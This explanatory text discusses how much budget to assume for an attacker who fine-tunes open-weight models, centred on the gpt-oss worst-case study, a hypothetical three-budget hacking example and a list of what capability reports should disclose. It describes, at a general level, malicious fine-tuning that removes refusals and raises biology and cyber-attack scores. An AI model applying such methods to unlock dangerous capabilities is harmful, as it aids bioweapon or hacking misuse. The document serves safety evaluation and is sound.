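The most detailed public example of an actor-based budget comes from OpenAI's 2025 release of its two open-weight gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of such a release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. The accompanying study specifies the budget that the word "feasibly" leaves open.

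In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, strong technical knowledge, good reinforcement-learning software and the ability to collect specialist data. They assumed the attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which puts the budget between what an ordinary user could spend and what training such a model would cost. At the chip prices used above, $5 million buys about 6 × 10²³ operations, so an attacker who spent that could stay well below the European threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model.

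The team then fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its private model o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level can give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. Scoring below o3 was therefore evidence that gpt-oss was below "High" too. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download, to estimate how much the release would add.

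| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
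| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach the High level in either domain, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but wouldn't significantly advance what was possible. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

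The same kind of attacker gained much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning substantially improved many of the biology scores, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. In cybersecurity, the model had never refused the test questions, and searching rarely helped. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, and more training on hacking problems did little to fix these. None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points.

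Allowing more attempts could raise the hacking score further. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when using their own computers to search public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. The right budget therefore depends on what the attacker is trying to do, even among attackers with the same amount of money.

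Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do. The error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little. But the study can't show how dangerous the existing open-weight models already were. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could gradually reach the High level even if each adds only a little, so they want developers to assess absolute risk too.

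The results also set a weaker upper limit on what attackers could do than the size of the budget suggests. The training datasets were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were simple, and the team did no further pre-training, which might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The team doubts that restoring it would bring a quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, another OpenAI model, whose biology data hadn't been reduced in the same way. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Most importantly, the study covers one team's work before release, whereas attackers can keep trying with methods invented later.

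### What developers disclose

Few public tests come with this much information about the attacker. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train special versions of each model to find out how much someone could increase its dangerous abilities. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to this when it was written, and OpenAI's public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is a clear example of the kind of test the essay recommends.

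One reader of the essay objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist at release, because people later build better tools and fine-tunes. This is a good reason to record the date of a result and repeat the test, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of versions the company can already make. The author replied that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions and don't seem to test those either.

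In OpenAI's gpt-oss documents, Wallace and colleagues describe the attacker they had in mind, the general kinds of training they used, the methods that didn't help and the ways in which they may have fallen short. A reader who thinks the budget was too small can therefore say where. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admits that some basic techniques were missing but doesn't list the affected evaluations or estimate how much higher the scores might have been. The employee commented that the models were far from the thresholds but didn't say how far.

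A statement that testers used "the best available techniques" is much less useful than either, because outsiders can't tell whether that meant a weekend of prompting or a year of reinforcement learning.

### One model under three budgets

Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model and wants to know whether it can solve 60% of a new set of 1,000 hacking exercises. A test team applies the best change it can find at each of three budgets. As a control, it spends the same amounts on an older public model known to lack the skill. The table gives the best scores after retesting on new exercises.

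| Budget | Basis | New model | Control | Does it reach 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | What a hobbyist could afford | 35% | 10% | Neither does |
| $500,000 | 1% of training cost | 64% | 31% | Only the new model does |
| $5 million | An attacker like the one assumed for gpt-oss | 79% | 66% | Both do |

With the smallest budget, the testers can report only that they failed to unlock the capability for $1,000. That may be enough for a private model that customers can only prompt, if the testers prompt better than the customers do. With $500,000, the new model has the capability and the control doesn't, so the result depends on something in the new model. A developer considering an open release should worry most about this result.

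With $5 million, the new model has the capability again, but so does the control, so an attacker with that much money could reach the same level without the new model. The result is also almost no evidence about what the new model might do by itself, because the training brought even the control up to the target.

The table shows only that the new model saves an attacker somewhere between almost nothing and nearly $5 million. The cheapest successful change costs between $1,000 and $500,000 for the new model, and between $500,000 and $5 million for the control. The testers would need to try more budgets within these ranges, particularly for the control, before they could say how much a release would help an attacker.

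All three results also depend on the target score. If a useful attack requires 80% on this test, none of the three budgets has unlocked that capability in either model. If 30% is enough, a hobbyist can reach it with the new model, and an attacker with $500,000 can reach it with the old one.

### What a capability report should state

A reader needs enough information to apply a different budget from the one the testers chose. A capability report should therefore state:

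- which version of the model the testers started from, including any safety training or filters, and whether they had access to the weights
- the task, the target level and the scoring rule, including how many attempts the model had at each question
- whether the aim was to find out what people could do with the model or what it might do by itself
- which kinds of change the testers tried, including those that failed
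- how much they spent on compute, data and labour, counting the search and the discarded runs, and how skilled the testers were
- the scores at several budgets, for the best run as well as the average, on questions that the testers hadn't used to choose the change
- the same results for a control and for models that are already public, with a note of any that received less effort
- the date of the tests and what would lead the developer to repeat them.

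Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details. Wallace and colleagues published only a general account of their training and kept the fine-tuned weights private, so that attackers couldn't copy their work. The size of the budget, the kinds of change and the scores reveal much less than the training data or the exact procedure.

A short summary for the example model could read: "In tests that ended in September 2026, a team of four security specialists raised the model's score from 12% to 64% by spending $500,000 on fine-tuning, including failed runs. The same effort raised an older public model's score to 31%. With $1,000, the team raised the newer model's score to 35%." A reader who thinks attackers have only $1,000 can use the 35% result, and one who thinks they have $5 million can ask for tests at that budget.
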